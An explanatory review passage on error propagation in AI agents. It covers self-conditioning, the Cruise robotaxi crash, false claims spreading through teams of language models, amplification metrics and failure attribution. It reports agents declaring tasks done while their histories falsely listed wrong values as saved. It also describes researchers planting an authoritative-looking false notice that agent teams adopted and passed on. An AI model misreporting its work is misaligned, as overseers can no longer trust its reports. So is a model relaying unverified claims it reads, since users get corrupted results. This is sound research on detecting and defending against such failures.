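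If the models ignored their earlier answers, the result may not carry over to tasks that depend on those answers. In this test, a model could recompute the total from the words alone. Qwen3 was also the only family of reasoning models tested. Asking ordinary Gemma 3 models to think step by step didn't remove the effect, although the researchers had to use artificial reasoning for the earlier turns. Showing models only the most recent turns reduced the effect, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on older turns.

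Self-conditioning only affects what happens after the first mistake, so it can't reduce the number of perfect runs. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step until it makes one, and a 10% chance at each step afterwards. Over 100 steps it makes 4.3 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if the chance stayed at 1%, but the chance of a perfect run is 37% in both cases. Self-conditioning therefore matters most when a run can still succeed after a few mistakes but not after many.

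### Failed actions in realistic agent tasks

Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. (GAIA tests general assistants, WebShop simulates an online shop, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text.) But an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it.

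*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary runs can be misleading. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history. Hard tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs, so this 33-point gap doesn't measure the harm done by the failed actions.

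To measure that harm, Wang and colleagues stopped runs partway and continued copies of them from the same state of the world, with the same number of actions left. They added turns to the history of some copies in which an action had failed without changing anything, and added neutral turns of the same length to others. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with an unedited history. The two figures in each cell are for runs stopped a quarter of the way through and halfway through.

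| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7, −4.3 | −0.9, −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7, −6.0 | −3.8, −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2, −8.8 | −5.6, −5.9 |

The failed actions lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. With three inserted turns, most of the loss came from the extra length. Earlier failures therefore do reduce performance in this setting, but by far less than the gap in ordinary runs suggests. However, some of those runs contained many more failures than the experiment added.

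A failed action is also useful information. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, take over 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value. With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few values right. This fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, even though the wrong one was still in place. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised it to 66%.

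In another experiment, an agent had just changed a database. Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether the change had really happened and whether the history reported success or failure. The models then completed the whole task at these rates:

| | Change is missing | Change is present |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the history was true. After a false report of success, they had no reason to think the change was missing, so they couldn't fix the omission. After a false report of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often made the same change twice. The researchers repeated the test with six more models, and in six of the eight models, the benefit of a success report clearly depended on whether the change was present.

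These experiments don't repeat the running-total test, because they changed what the history reported about the world as well as how many mistakes it contained. But they do limit what can be concluded from that test. Removing mistakes from a history helps when they are only bad examples, but it can do harm when their effects remain. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small models repeat a call that has just failed, also notes that clearing the history removes the diagnosis of the failure along with the bad example.

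Some evidence from ordinary runs seems to suggest the opposite. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, or the types of error they had already recovered from may be easier to recover from. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by adding or removing the first error and its recovery while keeping the later error the same.

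Injecting errors also has limits, because the effect may depend on the kind of mistake the researchers choose. An invalid action produces an error message, whereas many real mistakes look like successes. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a subtler method, which changes one detail of an agent's request after the agent has written it, such as replacing London with Manchester. The agent then receives a normal result for the wrong city and has to notice the error on its own.

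Researchers also can't learn from injection how often such mistakes occur, so they have to count them in ordinary runs. In the 1,350 runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their 319 cases, agents declared the task done 1,074 times. In 393 of those runs, the environment still contained a wrong value that the agent's history listed as successfully saved.

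## Errors passed between the parts of a system

When an agent saves a wrong value and reports that it is correct, the next program to read the value receives no sign of the error. The amount of harm depends on what the other parts of the system do with the value.

Suppose a supermarket's sales record shows 110 loaves for a day on which customers bought 100. A forecasting program uses each day's sales as its prediction for the next day, so it predicts 110. The program has made no local error, but it has passed on the error in the record unchanged, which is propagation. An ordering program orders bread in crates of 50 and rounds up, so it orders three crates instead of two. The error has grown from 10 loaves to 50, which is amplification. If the crates held 60 loaves, the program would order two for either prediction, and the error would disappear.

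The next evening, staff throw away 50 loaves. A program that chooses which products to stock treats the waste as a sign that customers no longer like the bread, and stops stocking it. The miscount has now caused a different kind of error, and this sequence is called a cascade.

Researchers don't always use the term "amplification factor" consistently. It may describe the size of an error, the share of runs that fail, or the amount of extra work a system does.

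### Hidden coupling and data cascades

Engineers prefer to build systems from parts that they can change separately. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google explained why machine learning makes this difficult and summarized the problem as "changing anything changes everything". A model learns the weights for all its inputs together, so a change to one input can alter how the model uses the others.

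A model might estimate the temperature from two equally noisy thermometers by giving each a weight of one half. An engineer then replaces the first with an instrument whose errors are typically half as large. The best weights are now 0.8 and 0.2, so retraining changes the weight on the second thermometer even though that thermometer hasn't changed. The system is now more accurate, but also more vulnerable to a fault in the first thermometer. If that thermometer starts to read 5 degrees too high, the estimate will be off by 4 degrees, compared with 2.5 under equal weights.

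Coupling can also make a correct repair harmful. Suppose one team's model predicts delivery times that are always ten minutes too short, and a second team, unable to change that model, adds ten minutes to its output. When the first team fixes its model, the second team's predictions become ten minutes too long. Sculley and colleagues also warned about undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing, so the owners can't warn the people who run those programs about a change.

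In a 2021 paper, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google studied how such problems arise in practice. They used the term "data cascade" for a series of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data and often becomes visible only much later. They interviewed 53 people building AI systems for high-stakes uses in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45% two or more in a single project.

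The 92% is a share of the people interviewed, not of AI projects, and someone who has worked on many projects has had many chances to see one go wrong. The interviews are therefore better evidence that people in very different workplaces knew the problem than of how often it occurred. Both papers date from a time when most teams trained their own models on data they had collected. Many developers now connect ready-made language models instead, but errors can still pass from one part of a system to another. The Gradient Institute wrote in a 2025 report on multi-agent risks that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

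### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

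Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times in the table are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is tracking her and soon predicts that she will cross its lane. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
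| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her and from then on detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath. |
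| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a restricted mode that slows it down. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

The robotaxi tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian accurately until the Nissan hit her. About two seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't check whether other road users might collide with each other. The robotaxi had been speeding up the whole time the pedestrian was in its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived.

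The software's first error was to lose track of a pedestrian. When it later braked, it was reacting to something in the road ahead, not to a record that she had just been hit a few feet away. To classify the collision, it relied on its tracking from just before impact. That tracking was poor, and the car's body partly blocked its laser sensors' view of her, so the software classed a frontal collision as a side impact.

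The classification determined what the car did next. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the collision software made the car either stay put or pull out of traffic, depending on the point of impact, its apparent severity and who else was involved. The software took the collision for a side impact, so it made the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept it from recognising this. Cruise describes the map error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause.

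The lost tracking led to the wrong classification, which led to the pullover, so the three form a cascade. The map error had a separate origin and happened to matter at the same moment, so it isn't part of the cascade. The investigators found no hardware or software fault. The parts worked as designed, in a situation the design did not handle.

The single correction that would have broken the chain of errors depends on which harm it was meant to prevent. To avoid hitting the pedestrian, the car had to brake as soon as she entered its lane. According to the engineering analysis that Koopman cites, braking then would have prevented contact, even allowing for the delay before the brakes took effect. In the half second before the first braking command, the car covered about 14 of the 21.5 feet between them. Cruise nevertheless wrote in its public summary that the car "unavoidably struck her".

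Three corrections might have prevented the dragging:

- **A correct classification.** Cruise says that with its later software update, the car would have remained stationary. But this requires the software to diagnose a collision correctly in the conditions where its sensors are weakest.
- **A correct map.** A car that recognised it was already in the outermost lane might have had no reason to pull over. Neither Cruise nor Koopman says that it would definitely have stayed put.
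- **A rule to wait.** Koopman argues that the car should not have moved after hitting an unidentified object until a remote operator had assessed the situation. Operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging her.

The rule to wait after a collision is the best candidate for a fix, because it would have worked even if the software misjudged the collision. Its drawback is that a stopped car can block the road. Stationary robotaxis had already blocked streets and emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for it, so the company had a reason to want its cars out of the way quickly. A short wait after a collision would have added little to that problem.

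The system that eventually stopped the car didn't depend on the failed classification and had no information about the pedestrian. It was a crude check that responded to a slipping wheel, which was slipping because her body was resisting the car's movement. The check acted several seconds too late, but without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

An error also spread among the people who responded. Remote contractors could see and hear what had happened but described it as a minor collision. Cruise's response team in San Francisco adopted that description and sent colleagues an alert that called the incident minor but did not include the video. The company raised the severity rating two hours later, and more than six hours passed before anyone wrote unambiguously in an internal message that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

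### One false claim in a team of language models

Teams of language models often work in the same way, with each agent reading what another has written and not the evidence for it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a false claim spreads through such a team, borrowing from the mathematics of infectious disease. They draw the team as a dependency graph, in which an arrow from agent $j$ to agent $i$ means that $i$ reads $j$'s output. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$, then

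$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+\bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if there is an arrow from $j$ to $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the chance that reading the claim once leads an agent to adopt it, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it after adopting it. The product is the probability that none of the agent's colleagues passes the claim on. The researchers estimated $\beta$ at 0.37 for teams in which everyone reads everyone else. An agent with three colleagues who all rely on the claim would have a 75% chance ($1-0.63^3$) of adopting it in a single round.

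When few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if

$$\beta\,\rho(A)>\delta$$

where $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the arrows multiply whatever passes around them repeatedly. In a team of four agents who all read each other, it is 3. With the estimated $\delta$ of 0.025, the expected number of agents relying on the claim would roughly double in the first round.

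The condition detects feedback that makes errors multiply, but it can miss errors that simply pass from one agent to the next. In a chain where each agent reads only the one before, there is no feedback, so $\rho(A)$ is 0 and the condition can't hold. Yet the researchers estimated $\beta$ for chains at 0.92, which means that a false claim is very likely to travel from one end to the other. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

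The researchers then tested six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. Two arranged the agents in a chain, two around a central coordinator, and two in a group where messages go to everyone. They placed one false but plausible statement, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on it, even in some teams that included a reviewer or a quality-assurance role.

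This result is less surprising given that developers train agents to follow instructions, and that the other agents may have had no way to find out that the notice was outdated. False claims rarely reached the final result when the researchers inserted them plainly into ordinary messages, but usually did when the researchers presented them as official or urgent. The experiments therefore show that these teams usually pass on false claims that seem to carry authority, but they do not show that every small error will spread through a team.

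How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. A correction in round 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one in round 6 after 3.9. But later corrections are bound to come after more contaminated work. To show that late corrections are less effective, Xie and colleagues would have had to measure how often the team recovered after them.

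### Tracking where each claim came from

The same researchers built a lineage layer, a program that sits between the agents and records where each claim came from. It splits a message into single factual statements and compares each with the statements it has already confirmed. It forwards any statement that follows from those and returns any that contradicts them to the sender, with the evidence, for rewriting. The setting that uses the fewest resources forwards uncertain statements with a warning label, and the strictest checks every one against outside sources.

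| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Lineage layer, cheapest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Lineage layer, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Lineage layer, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, an existing message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

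The increase from 32% to 89% is thus relative to agents that check their own work, not to an earlier version of the layer. In a related experiment with no defence, only 2.2% of final results were free of the false claim. AGrail kept most results free of the claim but seldom left the team with a usable result, which is why the third column is needed.

The researchers also removed parts of the layer to see which ones mattered. When the layer could identify false statements but not block them, the share of clean results fell to 3.1%, hardly better than with no defence. When it could block only whole messages instead of single statements, the share was 40%.

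The layer's main weakness is that it uses statements it has already confirmed to judge later ones. If it confirms something false, it will let through falsehoods that agree with it and send back for correction true statements that contradict it. The experiments began with a known false claim, so they don't show how often the layer would confirm a falsehood during months of ordinary use.

### How a wrong number changes on its way into a report

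A false claim may also become harder to recognise as agents rework it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a report on Boeing. The first agent gives a cost of $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second calculates a percentage increase from the false figure, and the third writes that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds". The fourth, which has never seen the company's accounts, approves the text because it is internally consistent.

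Singh and Pawar tested this with four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) answering 140 questions about company filings. They altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output and looked for the errors at each later stage. GPT-4o, working without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but 50.9% in the final report. The detection rate of a simple program that compared numbers with the correct ones fell from 91.9% to 67.1%.

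In the final report, neither detector flagged 23.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar count all of these as surviving undetected, but some may no longer have been in the text. When they ran a similar pipeline with a different model, only 60.7% of the altered numbers were still in the final text. A writer summarizing a page of figures in 400 words leaves many of them out, and a wrong number does no harm if it is left out.

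The paper's best-known figures come from another run, in which the researchers placed an automatic check at each handoff and gave the next agent an annotated correction. The share of errors that a check did not catch, which they call the escape probability, was 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. They conclude that by the last handoff, nearly 90% of errors have become almost impossible to catch.

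That conclusion doesn't follow, because each percentage is a share of all 346 errors, including those that had already left the text. By the last handoff, only 24.6% of the errors were still present. The check caught 10.7% of the original number, which is 43% of those that remained. If each check caught only errors that were still in the text, the corrected figures are as follows:

| Handoff | Reported escape probability | Errors still in the text | Share of those that the check missed |
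|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 24.6% | 96.8% | 22% |
| Analyst to writer | 48.3% | 70.2% | 26% |
| Writer to reviewer | 89.3% | 24.6% | 57% |

Errors still become harder to catch, especially after the writer turns the figures into prose, but the last check is much more effective than the original number suggests.

Singh and Pawar also multiply the three probabilities to predict the share of errors that will survive, which gives about 10.6% ($0.246\times0.483\times0.893$). The measured share was 16.2%, and they attribute the gap to rounding and to differences in how agents write numbers. But the product should be compared with the share of errors that got past all three checks, which was 23.1%. The first check alone missed 24.6%, so the other two together caught only another 1.5% of the errors. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the checks miss errors independently, but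 these three used the same method, so a number written in a form that the first check missed was likely to get past the others too.

Checks also often caught errors that were not then removed. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's output. About a third of the times a check intervened, the next agent removed the wrong number but didn't insert the right one, which left a gap in the report.

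The paper's main practical claim is that the timing of checks matters more than the method. With checks at every handoff, 16.2% of errors survived, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end. But no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it reported, so it could hardly reduce them. A fairer comparison would have sent the finished report back for correction. The experiment is good evidence for checking numbers before other agents build on them, but it doesn't show that a final check would fail if agents could correct the errors it found.

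### When errors shrink

Passing text from agent to agent can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of language models on questions from ten fields. They split each answer into claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported them, from 0 to 1. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Dividing the last score by the first gives their amplification factor, 0.644, where a value below 1 means the errors shrank.

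The results may differ from those for the financial reports because the agents received different information. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all the earlier answers, whereas Singh and Pawar gave each agent only the previous agent's text. An agent with the original question can answer it from scratch and detect a mistake. Also, one experiment inserted false numbers, while the other mostly let models make their own mistakes.

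The improvement is less clear than it looks from the factor alone, because factual accuracy fell slightly over the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent can lower the score for unsupported claims by making an answer vaguer, or by cutting the details most likely to be wrong, without making the answer more accurate. Both scores also depend on automated judgments about what a claim means. The results show that errors need not grow at each handoff, but not that adding agents makes answers more reliable.

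### Whether a team fails more often than one agent

The most widely quoted amplification factors come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The study compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. In an independent team, the agents never see each other's work, and a program joins their answers without checking them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and reviews the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to each other.

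The reported error amplification is 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agents failed 53.4% of the time, and even a team that failed at everything would fail less than twice as often.

The April 2026 version of the paper distinguishes two measures. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The trace-level factor, which gives the figures of 17.2 and 4.4, estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the recorded runs. The third column below shows the ratio of the average failure rates in the paper.

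| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these averages. By either calculation, independent teams do worse than single agents, and the other kinds of team do about as well as single agents.

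The trace-level factor also did little to predict performance. Its own effect was indistinguishable from zero ($p=0.658$) in a statistical model that included the other measures of coordination. One reason is that the researchers calculated one value for each arrangement of agents and used it for every task, so the factor can't explain why a centralised team does well at finance and badly at planning. Its effect is also hard to separate from those of the other measures that have one value per arrangement. The model contains five such measures, but five arrangements allow only four independent comparisons. The factor appeared to matter more on tasks where single agents did well, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of effects tested.

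It is also unclear what the factor measures. Independent agents exchange no messages, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them, yet these teams have by far the highest factor. The paper describes individual mistakes in independent teams as cascading to the final output. Under the definitions used here, that is propagation without correction rather than cascading, because no agent reads another's mistake and so none can make a further mistake because of it.

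A short argument gives a better idea of what to expect. Suppose $n$ agents each handle one part of a task, each makes an error with probability $p$, and any error ruins the result. As with the steps of a single run, the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{failure})\le np$$

A team of $n$ agents can fail at most $n$ times as often as one agent with the same error rate. Banu (2026) states this as a theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* and shows that adding a reviewer that catches each error with probability $d$ lowers the limit to $n(1-d)$ times. If three agents each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the team fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent. A reviewer that catches half of the errors lowers the team's failure rate to 14.3%.

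Banu treats the 17.2 as a ratio of error rates and finds it broadly consistent with the theorem, because unchecked teams do worse than centralised ones. But most of the teams had three agents, so a true ratio of error rates could not exceed 3 under the theorem's assumptions. The actual task-level ratios are well below 3.

The limit of $n$ times also holds when errors cascade because, as with self-conditioning, the further errors come only after the first mistake has ruined the result. Anything that raises the agents' error rates before the first mistake can break the limit. In these experiments, the agents in a team had to share the computing budget that a single agent had to itself, and they lost some information whenever they summarised their work for each other.

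Real tasks also differ in whether one agent's error ruins the result. On financial analysis, where agents could study news, filings and operations separately, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Independent teams succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for one agent. If three agents each had a 56.8% chance and all of them had to succeed, the team would succeed 18.3% of the time. Compounding alone could therefore produce a rate close to the one observed, without any agent misleading another, though the match may be a coincidence because the figures are averages over nine models.

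## Finding where a failure began

To prevent a failure from recurring, an engineer has to decide which step of the run to fix. Several steps may be wrong, and the one that looks worst often results from an earlier one. Researchers call this task failure attribution, but they differ on which step to look for.

### First mistake, root cause and decisive step

The first mistake is the earliest incorrect step in a trajectory, whether or not it did any harm. A root cause is a mistake that started a chain of errors leading to the failure and did not follow from an earlier mistake. The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success.

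Suppose a museum asks an agent to post printed invitations to a lecture, which the calendar lists for 7 pm in Room 12.

| Step | What the agent does | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes that the mailing list has 310 names, when it has 300 | First mistake, but nothing uses the number |
| 2 | Copies the time as 6 pm | Root cause |
| 3 | Copies the room as Room 2 | Root cause |
| 4 | Writes the invitation from its notes | Correct, given the notes |
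| 5 | Skips a comparison with the calendar that its instructions require | Decisive step |
| 6 | Has the invitations printed and posted | Nobody can undo this |

People would still go to the wrong room if only step 2 were corrected, and would still arrive at the wrong time if only step 3 were. The comparison at step 5 would have revealed both errors, although that step caused neither. If the instructions had not required that comparison, the run would have had no decisive step, because no single correction would have been enough.

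The usual formal definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The decisive error is then

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)}t,\qquad C(\tau)=\{(i,t): Z(\tau)=1,\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0\}$$

The definition also assumes that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in every run. Correcting the miscount at step 1 would count as preventing the failure, because steps 2, 3 and 5 would be corrected too. In practice, the annotators looked for the mistakes serious enough to cause the failure. The definition makes more sense if the same agent continues unaided after the correction and can repeat its other mistakes.

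Other researchers use different criteria for where a failure began. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs a model judge to prefer the step that introduced an error over later steps that repeat or amplify it, which would be step 2 here. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call a step decisive if it makes the goal unreachable, which would be step 6. The same answer can therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

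### Correcting one step and running the rest again

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected step by experiment. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use it to score models that examine a failed run and propose one replacement action:

1. Restore the environment to its state just before the chosen step.
2. Carry out the replacement action instead of the original one.
3. Let the same agent continue by itself, and check whether it completes the task.
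4. Repeat this five times, since the agent may act differently each time.
5. Do the same with the agent's original action as a control, and subtract the control's success rate.

The control is necessary because agents often succeed on a second try without any correction, and without a control a researcher would credit the repair with those successes too. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had already excluded any run that succeeded more than once when restarted five times from its first irreversible action. In one set-up in *MASIF* (2026), a study of teams of agents, restarting without changes rescued 42.1% of failed runs on maths problems, and repairing a step gave no clear additional benefit. Repairs did help in four of the seven set-ups tested.

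In one run from *ReplayRCA*, an agent handling refunds in a simulated online shop failed because of a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Nine of the 13 models that examined the run chose to change step 43 of 44, where the agent sent the email. Seven of their replacement emails led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email, a gain of 80 percentage points. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which gave a gain of 60 points. A third had it look up a different order at the same step, which gave a gain of 20.

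The last model changed a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three out of five for the control, so the attempted repair did harm. The control did better here than at step 43, probably because an agent restarted at step 42 writes the email again, so the control has to start from the same step as the repair.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should not attribute an agent's failure to something in its history without evidence from a rerun in which that part of the history was changed. A person or model reading a finished transcript can see that a mistake came before the failure but not whether the run would have succeeded without it.

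A replay can also differ from the run it is meant to reproduce. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would therefore have missed the fault, which was that the saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run. The fault never changed the final result in this test, which used a fixed policy instead of a language model.

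The method also needs an environment that investigators can restore to an earlier state. *DoVer* (2025), which tests explanations of team failures by intervening and rerunning, reports that adding checkpoints to existing systems took considerable engineering work. Investigators of real failures can't undo events such as the sending of the museum's invitations, so they often have only the transcript.

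### Assigning blame from a transcript

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset to test whether language models can find where a failure began. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, marking the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15–30% of their annotations before discussing them.

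GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it received the whole log at once. It was best at finding the step when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, but it was still right only 14.2% of the time on average, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. Accuracy was close to zero for logs of more than 90 steps.

Newer models alone are only modestly better at finding the step where a failure began. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models the whole log at once. The models found the exact step in 14.7–17.9% of cases, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o. One of the same models reached 52.7% using the DeFA procedure, which first maps which earlier results each step used, then follows suspicious results back to their sources and forward to their effects.

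In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, and a second agent compared it with another ranking at step 16 to find the films on both lists. The second agent left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table from step 12. Step 19 correctly counted the five films in the resulting list, but the right answer was six. DeFA therefore attributed the error to step 16, as the human annotators had.

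Visible problems often appear long after the mistake that caused them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent later steps on failed attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those attempts as the original mistake. The paper's method uses the attention weights of a 9-billion-parameter model to estimate which earlier steps each step drew on, and traces suspicion from later steps back to them. It found the right step in 47.6% of the Who&When logs from automatically designed agent teams and 34.5% of those from a hand-designed team, but in only 23.2% of logs from a team of the same design in another dataset.

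High scores can also come from how a benchmark was made. On Who&When Pro, where researchers inserted known errors into runs, DeFA found the exact step with the error in 80.3% of 300 text logs. But the same model found it in 69.7% when simply given the whole log, so the inserted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones.

Naagarajan and Streif found that an even simpler rule, always naming the last step, was right 67–96% of the time on three sets of simulated customer-service runs. Most of those runs failed because the agent gave up before finishing the task. No single action had ruined such a run, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures by replay, only 66 had a step that made the goal unreachable. On Who&When, rules like always naming the last step score only 12–16%, so the newer methods there have learned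 more than such rules. The original study's best result on the hand-designed team, 8.8%, was worse than always naming the last step.

Many failures have more than one plausible cause. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the 143 runs in another dataset, TRAIL, have several annotated errors. The annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marked every step that contributed to a failure instead of choosing one. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, likewise allow a run to have several causes, such as a forgotten constraint and a false assumption.

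A model that agrees with others about where a failure began is not necessarily good at repairing the run. In *ReplayRCA*, GPT-6 Astra picked the other models' most popular step more often than any other model, on 87% of runs, but ranked eighth at repairing them. The best at repair, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, though none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For 5 of the 62 runs, no model could repair the run with a single action.

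### First mistakes in 2,518 runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs. Agents used a computer through a text terminal in 1,851 of them, repaired software in 565 and analysed biological data in 102. The researchers released some of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Most of the agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which are now more than a year old, so current agents may recover from mistakes more often.

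A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. In at least the biology runs, the annotators' screen also showed a language model's suggestions, which may have made the two agree more often.

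Subtracting the published counts from the totals gives a full breakdown:

| | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| At least one labelled mistake | 343 | 783 |
| No labelled mistake | 804 | 588 |

Of the runs with a labelled mistake, 69.5% ended without solving the task. But 42% of the runs with no labelled mistake also failed, so the mistakes can't be responsible for all the failures in the first group. The difference is small in software, where 28% of runs with a mistake failed, compared with a little under a quarter of those without one (an estimate from the study's rounded percentages). It is larger in computer use, where 81% of runs with a mistake failed, compared with about half of those without one.

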